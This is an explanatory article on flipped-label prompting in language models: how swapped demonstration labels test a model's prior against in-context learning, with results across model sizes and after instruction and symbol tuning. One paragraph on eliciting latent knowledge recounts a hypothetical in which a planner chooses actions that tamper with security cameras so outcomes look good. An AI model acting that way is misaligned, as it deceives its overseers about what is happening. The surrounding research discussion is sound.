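# Flipped-label prompting as a test of what language models already believe

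## What is flipped-label prompting, and what could it say about a model's beliefs?

Flipped-label prompting is a way of testing language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A researcher shows the model a few worked examples of a task with the labels swapped, so that praise is labeled "negative" and complaints are labeled "positive", and then asks it to label a new case. The model may follow the examples or answer as it would have without them. Researchers first used the test to study how models learn from examples. Some now hope it can also reveal a model's beliefs, since a model that keeps giving the right answer despite consistently wrong examples may be drawing on something it already knew.

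Flipped-label prompting involves in-context learning. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. During in-context learning, the model picks up the task from its prompt while its weights stay the same, so it doesn't retain what it learned once the prompt is gone. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard term "demonstrations" for the worked examples in the prompt, each an input followed by its label.

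### One prompt, four sets of labels

A prompt might list four short film reviews, each followed by "Label:" and a label, and then a fifth review with a blank label that the model has to fill in.

| Review | Correct | Flipped | Random | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A warm, funny film with a lovely ending." | positive | negative | positive | foo |
| "Two hours I will never get back." | negative | positive | positive | bar |
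| "The whole cast is superb." | positive | negative | negative | foo |
| "Flat jokes and a plot that goes nowhere." | negative | positive | negative | bar |
| "I left the cinema grinning." | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) | (blank) |
| *Answer that fits the demonstrations* | positive | negative | none | foo |

When the labels are correct, the model's answer can come from its prior or from the mapping from inputs to labels that the demonstrations show. The prior is the model's leaning towards an answer before the demonstrations influence it. It comes from training, where words like "grinning" and "positive" appeared in similar contexts. Both the prior and the mapping favour "positive", so a right answer doesn't show which of them produced it.

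When the labels are flipped, the model's prior still favours "positive", the natural answer, but the demonstrations favour "negative", the flipped answer. Resistance is the degree to which the model keeps giving the natural answer.

Random labels remove the mapping between inputs and labels without replacing it. Min and colleagues drew each label at random from the permitted set and found that this lowered the performance of most of their 12 models by zero to five percentage points. They attribute the small drop to other useful information in the demonstrations, such as the list of permitted labels, the kind of text to expect and the layout. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, dispute that random labels barely hurt performance, because the damage grows with longer prompts and shows up more clearly in a model's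 probabilities than in its accuracy. Either way, random labels are a different test from flipped ones, because a model can do well on random labels by ignoring them. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) draws the contrast with flipped labels, which follow a consistent rule and test whether the model infers it.

Neutral labels remove the prior instead. "Foo" has no more to do with praise than "bar" has, so the model can learn which label means what only from the demonstrations. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) used foo and bar in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. Kossen and colleagues used A and B, and checked that these labels were neutral by swapping them. The models learned both assignments about equally well. They learned correct labels fastest, arbitrary ones more slowly, and flipped ones slowest. Arbitrary and flipped labels follow equally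 consistent rules, so the extra slowness on flipped labels roughly measures how hard it is to overcome the prior.

The strength of that prior depends partly on the model's training. A base model has learned only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model has also been trained on tasks phrased as requests, such as a question about the sentiment of a sentence followed by the answer "Positive". Wei and Zhou (2023) point out in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, a blog post about the paper of the same name, that this further training could plausibly strengthen the prior, because the model practices using labels with their ordinary meanings, or strengthen its ability to learn from examples, because the training rewards that too.

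### Probabilities and log-odds

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and the software picks one from that list. Suppose that with no demonstrations the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.72 and "negative" 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other tokens. The ratio of "positive" to "negative" is 9 to 1, and its natural logarithm, about 2.2, is the log-odds, or margin, in favour of "positive". A margin of zero means the two labels are equally likely, and a negative margin means "negative" is more likely.

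After four flipped demonstrations are added, the probabilities might become 0.60 and 0.30. The ratio has fallen to 2 and the margin to about 0.7. The most likely answer is still "positive", so the count of correct answers is unchanged, although the demonstrations have removed two thirds of the margin. With more demonstrations the probabilities might reach 0.30 and 0.60, a margin of −0.7, and only then would the count change. Kossen and colleagues prefer probabilities for this reason, as they often found large shifts in a model's confidence while its accuracy barely changed. This matters when studying resistance to flipped labels, because a model whose answers have stayed the same may be one demonstration away from changing them.

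### What the scores mean

Lu and colleagues flip the labels in the demonstrations but still score the model against the correct labels, so a low score means that the model followed the flip. A model that gets 80% right with correct labels, and then follows flipped ones perfectly, scores 20% because it reverses its answer to every review. A score of 50% means that neither the flipped labels nor the model's existing beliefs dominate its answers.

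Several quite different models could produce that middle score. One might give the two labels roughly equal probability on every review, another might keep its original answer on half of them and follow the flipped labels on the rest, and a third might be unable to do the task. The score under correct labels identifies the third, and log-odds can distinguish the first two. The correct-label score also limits how far a faithful flip can lower accuracy. A model that scores only 60% with correct labels would still score 40% if it reversed every answer, so a small drop may reflect weak ability as easily as a strong prior.

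Other papers flip the answer key along with the labels in the prompt. Kossen and colleagues score against the replacement label, as do Lu and colleagues in one appendix. A score of 80% can therefore mean that a model mostly kept the original labels or that it mostly adopted the replacements, depending on the answer key. Subtracting from 100 doesn't always convert one score to the other, because small models sometimes reply with something that isn't a label.

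The headline measure in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) has a more serious flaw. The "semantic override rate" counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which no answer can do, so the rate is zero for every possible model. Krishna Kumar nevertheless reads the zero as a finding about what small models cannot learn. The study, which covers eight open models with between one and twelve billion parameters (weights), also usefully reports separate scores for agreement with the truth, with the model's own answer before any demonstrations, and with the mapping in the prompt. Those scores look much less absolute. On one set of film reviews, with eight flipped demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the natural answer 47.4% of the time and the flipped answer 52.6%.

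With three or more classes, a label has no single opposite to swap with, so researchers usually rotate the labels, giving each class the name of the next and the last class the name of the first (a cyclic permutation). In a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Krishna Kumar changes "entailment" to "neutral", "neutral" to "contradiction" and "contradiction" to "entailment". Every example of a class still gets the same wrong label, so the model can still learn a rule, but chance accuracy in this three-class task is one in three, not 50%.

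The extra class helps distinguish copying from confusion, because a confused model can then choose a wrong label that the demonstrations never suggested. With only two labels, every wrong answer is also the flipped answer. On one three-label dataset, the same Llama model chose the true label 58.9% of the time, the rotated label 27.0% and the remaining label about 14%. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) used tasks with more than two classes to test whether GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, copies false demonstrations or is merely confused by them. It found that GPT-J copies them, choosing the rotated label about twice as often after forty demonstrations as at the start, averaged over nine datasets.

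### From resistance to knowledge

A model that resists false labels, or learns them more slowly than true ones, may already have known the answer. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*. They disturbed a model's activations, the numbers that pass through it as it reads, by setting some to zero at random (dropout) or adding random amounts to them (Gaussian noise). They then used labelled demonstrations to teach the model to tell the two apart. Two Qwen models learned worse when the labels were swapped, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a prior towards the correct names. They compare the set-up to the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Literate people are slow at this because they cannot help reading the word. As a control,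 the researchers used X and Y as labels. For Qwen3-32B, one of the two models, the gap between the two ways of assigning the labels became much smaller, and which way worked better depended on which disturbance was stronger.

A model's failure to resist flipped labels is poor evidence of ignorance, because following them well also takes knowledge. To score 0% against the true labels, a model has to tell praise from complaint in every review and then write the opposite. Larger models generally know more, yet in the 2023 experiments of Lu and colleagues they followed flipped labels more readily. Halawi and colleagues start from the conjecture that a model given false demonstrations often "knows" the right answer and "says" the wrong one. Resistance alone doesn't prove knowledge either, since a model that never learned the flipped mapping would also keep giving natural answers.

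If the hypothesis holds, flipped-label prompting could help reveal latent knowledge, which is information a model has but doesn't show in its ordinary answers. Getting this information out is called elicitation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on the problem in December 2021. Its main example, reproduced on GreaterWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page, is a model that predicts what security cameras will show. A planner uses the predictions to choose actions that look good on camera, and some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model has the information that the picture is false, and the problem is how to train it to report that. According to ARC, the core difficulty is translating between the AI's model of the world and a human's.

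To measure latent knowledge, *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs each correct answer to a question with each plausible wrong one and defines knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The scores may be external, computed from the model's output probabilities, or internal, computed from its activations. A model has hidden knowledge when an internal score gives a higher share than every external score. The internal score came from a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on activations to tell right answers from wrong. Across three models, measured knowledge was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the external scores. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

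*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) uses a quite different definition, under which a model has latent knowledge of a term if at least one of 50 sampled answers is right. Gekhman and colleagues' most striking cases would almost certainly not qualify. Flipped-label tests fit the stricter definition badly because they rely on output probabilities, so any knowledge they found would already count as external. At most, they could reveal knowledge that a plain question misses but a cleverer prompt brings out, which would still be useful.

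### What "believe" can mean here

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all, and an experiment on film reviews will not settle the question. A workable definition is that a model believes something to the extent that one underlying leaning explains its responses across many prompts. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently worded prompts about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

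By that standard, a single flipped-label result is only one observation of a belief. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, also require that a belief survive challenge and that the model represent it internally the way it represents things it learned in training. False facts that they only placed in a prompt failed both tests. The model used them in related tasks but often dropped them when it was argued with. The same may well be true of flipped demonstrations, in which case a model that follows them has changed its answers but not its beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, use "believes" to mean "behaves as if it believes", and concede that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model believes a fact in the prompt or has learned to go along with it.

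Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use before they call an internal representation belief-like. *Are language models rational?* (2024) raises the possibility that people could learn a fact by interacting with a model that merely stores the information without knowing it. Storing the information might be enough for someone who only wants the right answer.

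What flipped-label prompting can show about a model's beliefs depends on what the labels are about. In the film-review prompt, the prior is that "positive" goes with praise. Resistance to the flipped labels there shows that the model knows how people use the word, which hardly anyone doubted. If the demonstrations are instead statements labelled "true" or "false", and the prompt marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as false, a model needs to know the facts as well as the meaning of "true" to keep giving the natural answers. Most flipped-label experiments have used tasks of the first sort, such as classifying sentiment, topic or hate speech. The dropout experiment is closer to the second. A language model can easily have learned the meaning of "dropout" from its training text, but Fornasiere and colleagues wanted to know whether it could connect the word to something happening in its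 own activations.

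## Do larger models follow flipped labels more readily?

Early evidence suggested that wrong labels have little effect on models of any size. In 2022, Min and colleagues tested six language models, from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters to GPT-3, which they took to have 175 billion. They counted these as 12 models because they ran each one in two ways. The direct method compares how likely each label is given the input, and the channel method compares how likely the input is given each label. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, and the 26 datasets covered sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech, question answering and other tasks. Random labels lowered scores by an average of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks.

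If the labels in a prompt hardly affect a model's answers, larger models should not follow flipped labels more readily than smaller ones. Flipped labels test whether labels matter better than random labels do, because the effects of right and wrong random labels roughly cancel out. When every label is flipped, a model that learns anything from the pairing of inputs and labels should move towards the flipped answer.

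Min and colleagues tested prompts in which every label was wrong on nine of their datasets. In a two-label task, this is the same as flipping the labels. MetaICL, a GPT-2 model with extra training in learning from demonstrations, kept 92% of its classification gains from demonstrations. GPT-J, which has about eight times as many parameters, lost nearly ten points. The difference may be partly due to size, but the two models were also trained differently.

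Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Learning Behaviour of In-Context Learning*, disputed the idea that correct labels matter little. They gave GPT-2 Large, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J 16 demonstrations from each of six classification datasets. Making all the labels wrong lowered the average score by 8.5 points for GPT-2 Large and 17.9 for GPT-J. They concluded that larger models are more sensitive to wrong labels, but GPT-2 XL, the mid-sized model, lost only 6.5 points, which doesn't fit that conclusion very well.

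Their scores also don't show whether a model followed the wrong labels or was confused by them. The scores are macro-F1, which averages a separate score for each label. A model that gave every input the same label would get about 33% in a balanced two-label task. GPT-J averaged 54.0% on the two-label tasks with correct labels and 37.8% with wrong ones. Getting stuck on one label would explain that fall at least as well as learning the flip would.

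### Flipping more and more of the labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, designed their experiment specifically to test flipped labels. They used five families of models. OpenAI's were GPT-3, InstructGPT (trained to follow instructions) and Codex (trained on code). Google's were PaLM, with 8, 62 or 540 billion parameters, and Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version. In six two-label tasks, the models had to judge whether a film review was positive, whether a piece of financial news was positive, whether a sentence was subjective, whether two questions were duplicates, whether one sentence followed from another (textual entailment), and whether a comment was hate speech.

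Each prompt contained 32 demonstrations, 16 per label, in an "Input" and "Output" format with no description of the task. The researchers raised the share of flipped labels in steps from none to all and scored the answers against the true labels throughout. In a two-label task, flipping half the labels makes them uninformative, so the midpoint of this scale is equivalent to random labels.

The small models' scores stayed fairly flat as more labels were flipped. The strongest InstructGPT model, text-davinci-002, scored 90.3% with correct labels and 22.5% with every label flipped. PaLM models went as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to about chance, so the demonstrations weakened their natural answers but did not make them consistently give the flipped ones.

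The score of text-davinci-002 fell by 67.8 points to 22.5%, which is 84% of the largest possible fall. Reversing every answer would have lowered the score by 80.6 points, to 9.7%. Sampling error can't explain a change of this size, because with 100 test items per task, the standard error is at most five points on one task and about two on an average of six.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges with scale. Their evidence that some models follow flipped labels is much better than their evidence that size is the cause. OpenAI had not published the sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models, so the researchers assumed a size order within each family. They also counted the largest GPT-3 model, davinci, as "small" because it behaved like the small ones. This is somewhat circular, because if behaviour decides which models count as large, large models will follow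 flipped labels by definition.

Davinci's result may also have a simpler explanation. On duplicate questions and textual entailment, it did no better than guessing even with correct labels, so it had no reliable answers to reverse. PaLM gives a cleaner comparison because its three sizes shared the same training data and procedure, but the comparison covers only five tasks because the entailment prompts were too long for PaLM.

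The effect of size also depended on the task. When the models had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, flipped labels lowered the scores of every model, including the smallest. Wei and colleagues could not say why. One plausible reason is that the models had only a weak prior for these labels, since people often write "positive" near praise but rarely write "objective" near a factual sentence.

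Some results from Kossen and colleagues fit this explanation. They measured entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one label and high when it spreads the probability evenly. On the subjectivity task, the entropy of three Llama 2 models was at most 0.10 higher with flipped labels than with correct ones. The difference reached 0.52 on film reviews and 1.00 on news topics. So with flipped labels, these models were almost as sure of their answers on the subjectivity task as with correct ones, but much less sure on film reviews.

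### Why more knowledge can mean less resistance

The results of Wei and colleagues are hard to reconcile with the idea that resistance to flipped labels measures knowledge. Among the InstructGPT models, text-davinci-002 was the best at ordinary classification and also followed flipped labels the most. If resistance measured knowledge, it would score lowest of these models on knowledge of film reviews. Wei and colleagues point out that larger models presumably have stronger priors, which should make the flip harder for them.

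Their experiments with neutral labels suggest that smaller models rely more on the meaning of the label words. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the ordinary label words, the scores of small models dropped a lot and those of large models only a little. On textual entailment with neutral labels, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B stayed around chance, while PaLM-540B did well above it. The two smaller Codex models were near chance on both entailment and hate speech, while the largest, code-davinci-002, scored over 80% on both.

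Code-davinci-002's accuracy changed little when Wei and colleagues replaced "foo" and "bar" with numbers, letters or the names of fruit, or swapped which label went with which class. With "foo" and "bar", the model's average accuracy stayed between 77.9% and 87.7% across six prompt layouts. But when the researchers replaced every word in the inputs with another word from the same prompt, even the largest models dropped to chance on almost every dataset. Learning a neutral label still takes knowledge of the subject, because the model has to recognise what the "foo" reviews have in common.

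Wei and colleagues then compared neutral and flipped labels, this time counting an answer as right if it fitted the demonstrations. Neutral labels were almost always easier. The largest gap was 74 points, for text-curie-001, a mid-sized InstructGPT model, on film reviews. The model could learn from 32 demonstrations that good reviews were "bar", so it could tell the reviews apart and pick up a new label for them. It had much more trouble learning that good reviews were "negative", probably because its prior interfered.

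The smallest and largest models had smaller gaps. Small models often did badly with both kinds of label, so when they kept the natural answer, they may have failed to learn the new mapping. Large models did fairly well with both. Resistance therefore depends on how strong the prior is relative to what the model learns from the demonstrations. A larger model can have a stronger prior and still resist less if its learning increases even more.

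The neutral-label score is an essential check when using resistance to flipped labels as evidence of knowledge. If a model resists flipped labels but can't learn neutral ones, its resistance is weak evidence of knowledge. If it learns neutral labels easily and still resists flipped ones, as text-curie-001 did, its prior is probably responsible. The check doesn't help when a model follows both kinds of label, because its prior might be weak, or strong but outweighed by the demonstrations, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two.

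Learning from demonstrations doesn't depend only on size either. In a separate experiment, Wei and colleagues had models classify lists of numbers instead of text, based on whether a weighted sum of the numbers passed a hidden threshold. With 16 numbers per list, the largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 points and the smaller ones by no more than nine. But the three PaLM models did about equally well, although the largest had almost 70 times as many parameters as the smallest. Some other difference between the models, perhaps in their training, must matter.

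### Later tests of the size effect

Kossen and colleagues reject the sharp division between small and large models. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using as many demonstrations as fit in each prompt. The large models in their main comparison predicted the flipped labels better than chance, but their predictions were less certain than with correct labels. They report the same pattern across models and tasks, and state that their results do not support the claim that flipped labels leave small models' predictions unchanged.

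The two studies disagree less than this suggests. The smallest GPT-3 model in Wei and colleagues' experiment had roughly 350 million parameters, and a small model in Kossen and colleagues' study is about 20 times larger. Kossen and colleagues could also fit many more than 32 demonstrations in a prompt on most tasks, and extra demonstrations can partly overcome a model's resistance to flipped labels.

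Even so, their figures show no steady gain from size. On film reviews, the extra uncertainty that flipped labels caused in Llama 2 fell from 0.52 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.48 at 13 billion and 0.17 at 70 billion. On news topics, it rose from 0.75 to 0.95 and then 1.00. A result on film reviews may therefore not carry over to other tasks. The news trend doesn't prove that the larger model was worse at learning the flip, since the extra uncertainty also grows if a model becomes more certain with correct labels.

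*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) provides the clearest later support for an effect of size. It found that the log-odds in favour of the flipped answer rose from −0.03 to 1.05 across four Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, because the pull of the demonstrations grew faster with size than the prior did.

### Can small models flip their labels?

Krishna Kumar drew a much stronger conclusion in 2025, stating in the paper's title that small models "cannot flip their labels". The study covered eight tasks, with up to eight demonstrations in total. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of zero, but the rate is zero by definition for any model, even one that learned the flip perfectly.

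The share of answers that match the flipped label is more informative. Without demonstrations, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was right about 90% of the time on SST-2, a set of short film reviews, and 92% on IMDB, a set of longer ones. With eight flipped demonstrations, its accuracy fell to just under 50% on both. Every valid answer in a two-label task matches either the correct label or the flipped one, so slightly more than half its answers matched the flipped labels. Krishna Kumar describes such outputs as satisfying neither the prior nor the demonstrations, but this model was following the demonstrations about half the time.

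The model's accuracy on SST-2 might well have fallen further with a longer prompt. It was 86.6% after one flipped demonstration, 76.4% after two, 68.6% after four and 47.4% after eight, with no sign of levelling off. Flipped sentiment labels were also slow to learn in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), where a model needed substantially more examples to adopt them than to take on a persona.

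Krishna Kumar's full results for SST-2 show how much the eight models differed. The last column is each model's fall in accuracy divided by the largest fall that reversing its answers could produce. A value above 50% means the model gave the flipped answer more often than the natural one.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy with 8 correct labels | Accuracy with 8 flipped labels | Share of possible fall |
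|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (base) | 8 | 91.9% | 37.4% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 | 92.5% | 47.4% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 | 94.0% | 52.1% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct | 3 | 90.7% | 55.8% | 43% |
| Mistral Instruct | 7 | 91.8% | 60.9% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 93.1% | 63.0% | 35% |
| Gemma 3 | 1 | 84.2% | 66.9% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 | 4 | 90.7% | 81.6% | 11% |

The base Llama model followed the flipped labels more often than not, which is hard to reconcile with the title. Its accuracy with flipped labels averaged 45.5% over the study's five two-label tasks. The largest GPT-3 model had more than 20 times as many parameters and four times as many demonstrations, but its accuracy fell only to about chance in Wei and colleagues' average. The two averages cover different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a small modern model can follow flipped labels to a degree that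 once seemed to require a huge model.

Size doesn't predict the order in the table very well. Gemma 3 is the best family to check because it appears in three sizes, all instruction-tuned. The 4-billion-parameter model resisted flipped labels more than the smaller and larger models on SST-2, and had the highest accuracy of the three with flipped labels on IMDB, duplicate questions and hate speech. This resembles Wei and colleagues' finding that mid-sized models resisted most. But three models from one family are too few to establish that pattern, and the largest resisted most on another paraphrase task.

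Two of Krishna Kumar's other tasks show that a fall in accuracy can overstate how far a model follows the demonstrations. On news topics, which have four labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy fell from 85.6% with correct labels to 43.9% with rotated ones, but it chose the rotated label only 20.8% of the time. The other two labels, which matched neither the truth nor the demonstrations, made up about 35% of its answers, or nearly 18% each, which suggests that the wrong labels mostly confused the model.

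Another problem, seen on the hate speech task, is that a small model can appear to overcome its prior when that prior already favoured the wrong answer. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters scored 73.0% with eight correct labels and 35.9% with eight flipped ones. That is 81% of the possible fall, close to text-davinci-002's figure for six tasks. But the same model scored only 30.2% without any demonstrations, so its prior mostly agreed with the flipped labels and conflicted with the correct ones. The three models with the lowest scores under flipped labels on this task had all scored below 50% without demonstrations.

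Tests of resistance to flipped labels usually assume that the model would have given the true label without the demonstrations. On hard tasks, that assumption can be wrong. Sorting the test items by the model's answers before the demonstrations would be better. It would also help show what the model believes, because a model that resists the flipped labels may be repeating a wrong answer it gave before the demonstrations.

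The wording of the prompts may have added to the resistance. Krishna Kumar began each sentiment prompt with an instruction to classify the review as positive or negative, and kept it when the labels were flipped, so the instruction and the demonstrations supported different answers. Wei and colleagues gave no such instruction in their main experiments. When they added task words such as "Review" and "Sentiment" to prompts with neutral labels, the smallest Codex model did worse on all three datasets they tried, while the largest was relatively unaffected. Such wording could make small models appear more resistant to flipped labels than they are.

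### A study where small models did learn the flip

*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* found that even smaller models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, can learn flipped labels. Three of the seven models tested were transformers, the design behind most current language models. Transformers look back over all the earlier tokens in a prompt. Two were state-space models, which carry forward a running summary of the text, and two were hybrids. The researchers gave them up to 32 demonstrations from 16 datasets, including sentiment and hate speech, and scored their answers against the flipped labels. All seven did better with flipped demonstrations than with none.

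This result appears to contradict Krishna Kumar, largely because of how it was scored. The study reports how much each model improved over its own score without demonstrations, and that starting score is low when the labels are flipped. Suppose a model gives the natural answer 70% of the time without demonstrations, so it scores 30% against the flipped labels. If the demonstrations confuse it until it guesses at random, its score rises to 50%, an improvement of 20 points without any learning. A model can also learn part of the rule, improve from 30% to 45%, and still give the natural answer most of the time.

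The same arithmetic may explain an odd result in the study. Mamba2, a state-space model, and Zamba2, a hybrid, barely improved with correct demonstrations but clearly improved with flipped ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the models can learn associations absent from their training data. A low starting score may also have left more room for improvement. Confusion probably doesn't fully explain the gains, since they grew with the number of demonstrations, but we would need scores for each answer to determine how much the models learned.

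The tasks and models also differed. Krishna Kumar deliberately chose tasks whose label words have strong meanings, and six of the eight models were instruction-tuned, which tends to increase resistance. The state-space study used base models and a broader collection of tasks that Min and colleagues had assembled, some of which probably gave the models only a weak prior. It also allowed four times as many demonstrations. These conditions should produce more movement towards the flipped answer.

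The studies' results mostly agree once the scores are made comparable. Krishna Kumar's tables also show flipped demonstrations moving the small models a long way towards the flipped answer on sentiment tasks. The studies differ on whether that counts as learning the new rule. A model that follows the rule on 52.6% of reviews has clearly responded to the demonstrations, but it is too unreliable to be used to apply the rule.

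Some tasks also make flipped labels harder to follow for reasons that have little to do with what the labels mean. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle in which a model reads a list of movements and says whether they lead back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, the model did very badly when it learned from the prompt alone, and significantly better when its weights were trained on the examples. The model has to solve the puzzle before it can reverse the answer, so a failure might come from either step.

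### The missing tests on frontier models

There appears to be no published flipped-label test of the strongest models of 2025 and 2026, or of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The models in the studies above are either several years old or fairly small. If the trend in Gao and Gao's four Qwen models continued, a frontier model would follow a simple flip after a few demonstrations, and its resistance on film reviews would reveal almost nothing about what it already believes. But this extrapolates from 8 billion parameters to models that are probably far larger and have had much more training of other kinds.

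Reasoning would complicate the measurement too. A reasoning model could write that the labels seem to be reversed and then decide what to do about it. Its answer would depend partly on that decision, and the two labels' final probabilities would mostly reflect what it had just written. Researchers would probably have to compare answers with and without reasoning.

In the closest recent experiment, *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested versions of Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4 on pictures whose colours or object counts conflicted with what the models had learned to expect. For the two larger models it examined most closely, 16 demonstrations greatly raised the probability of the right answer on these pictures but hardly changed it on ordinary ones.

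This shows that fairly recent models can override a strong prior when given a short prompt. However, the labels in the demonstrations were correct, so this isn't a flipped-label test. The models had to report what was in the picture instead of relying on their prior. Flipped labels would have pushed them away from the truth, and a model might respond quite differently to that.

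## How does later training change the response to flipped labels?

The PaLM models that followed flipped labels were base models. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues gave the same flipped prompts to Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version. Base PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, but no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance. On every task, each Flan-PaLM model followed the flipped labels less than the PaLM model of the same size.

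The results with neutral labels suggest that instruction tuning didn't simply make the models worse at learning from demonstrations. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points on average and almost matched PaLM-62B, a model nearly eight times its size. The difference varied a lot by task. Flan-PaLM-8B was 28 points better than PaLM-8B on film reviews but 23 points worse at telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

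### How a model can learn better and resist more

Both results can be true, as an example in log-odds shows. Suppose a base model's prior favours the natural answer by 1, and the demonstrations add 1.5 to whichever answer they support. With neutral labels, the prior has no effect, and the model favours the right label by 1.5. With flipped labels, the demonstrations outweigh the prior by 0.5, so the model follows them.

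Now suppose that instruction tuning raises the pull of the demonstrations from 1.5 to 2 and the pull of the prior to 3. The model does better with neutral labels because the demonstrations have a stronger pull. With flipped labels, it now favours the natural answer by 1. These numbers are invented, and simply adding the two influences may be too crude, but the example shows that tuning can strengthen learning from demonstrations and still make the model less likely to follow flipped labels, if it strengthens the prior more.

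Wei and colleagues also reached this conclusion. They left open whether tuning strengthens a model's associations between labels and meanings or makes the model rely more on associations it already had. Only strengthening the associations would change what the model has learned about the labels.

The training data is a plausible reason for the change. Instruction-tuning prompts usually describe the task and use labels with their ordinary meanings, so a model can often find the right answer without using the demonstrations. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect with facts in *Context-Parametric Inversion*. During instruction tuning, models at first relied more on information in the prompt that contradicted what they had learned, then less. A workshop version of the paper attributes the decline to training examples whose context agrees with what the model already knows.

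Instruction tuning doesn't have to increase resistance to flipped labels, because a different mix of training data can have the opposite effect. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* that models trained on examples with supporting text relied more on the text they were given and less on stored knowledge.

### Symbol tuning

Wei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Symbol Tuning Improves In-Context Learning in Language Models*, designed training that forces a model to use the demonstrations. They started with Flan-PaLM and 22 public classification datasets. For each training prompt, they took two to ten demonstrations per class from one dataset, left out the task description, and replaced each label with a symbol drawn at random from about 30,000 numbers, letter combinations and English words.

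In one prompt, every positive review might be labelled "lantern" and every negative one "gravel". The next prompt would use other symbols, so the model had to work out the mapping from the demonstrations rather than memorise what "lantern" meant. Training adjusted the model's weights to make the right symbol more likely. It took 4,000 steps for the models with 8 and 62 billion parameters and 1,000 for the largest, while Google's original instruction tuning had taken at least 21,000.

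The researchers then tested the models on six two-label tasks that neither round of training had included. The tasks were to detect hate speech, complaints, subjective sentences, unfair contract terms, reports of harmful drug reactions, and legal sentences that overrule an earlier decision. Each prompt had four demonstrations per class, all with flipped labels. The answer key was flipped too, so a high score means the model followed the flipped labels. Symbol tuning had used no flipped labels.

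The table gives averages over the six tasks. "Before" means ordinary Flan-PaLM, and the correct-label scores come from prompts without a task description.

| Flan-PaLM model | Correct labels, before | Correct labels, after symbol tuning | Flipped labels followed, before | Flipped labels followed, after symbol tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 76.3% | 71.0% | 26.5% | 53.0% |
| 62B | 80.0% | 83.5% | 23.8% | 57.5% |
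| 62B, longer pretraining | 81.5% | 85.5% | 27.3% | 62.3% |
| 540B | 84.5% | 86.3% | 20.7% | 54.7% |

Symbol tuning raised the share of flipped answers by 26.5 to 35 percentage points. In a control, the same number of extra steps of ordinary instruction tuning changed that share by at most 1.5 points for each model. The increase therefore came from the content of the symbol-tuning data rather than from the extra training.

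The final scores are still close to 50%, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the average is not significantly better than guessing. A model can reach 50% just by losing its preference for the natural answer. This happened in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, where models fine-tuned on fewer than ten flipped examples seemed to beat prompting because they were close to guessing. But the symbol-tuned models did learn the flip on some tasks, scoring well above chance on overruling, subjectivity and complaints. No ordinary Flan-PaLM model did that on any task. Overall, the symbol-tuned models followed flipped labels about as well as base PaLM or better, so symbol tuning roughly undid the effect of instruction tuning.

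### Did symbol tuning change what the models knew?

A few thousand steps of training on arbitrary symbols would probably not change much of what a model knows about complaints or hate speech. The larger models' scores with correct labels support this. They rose by about two to four points, which could be chance because the six tasks had only 400 test items in total. Resistance to flipped labels fell by more than 30 points in the same models.

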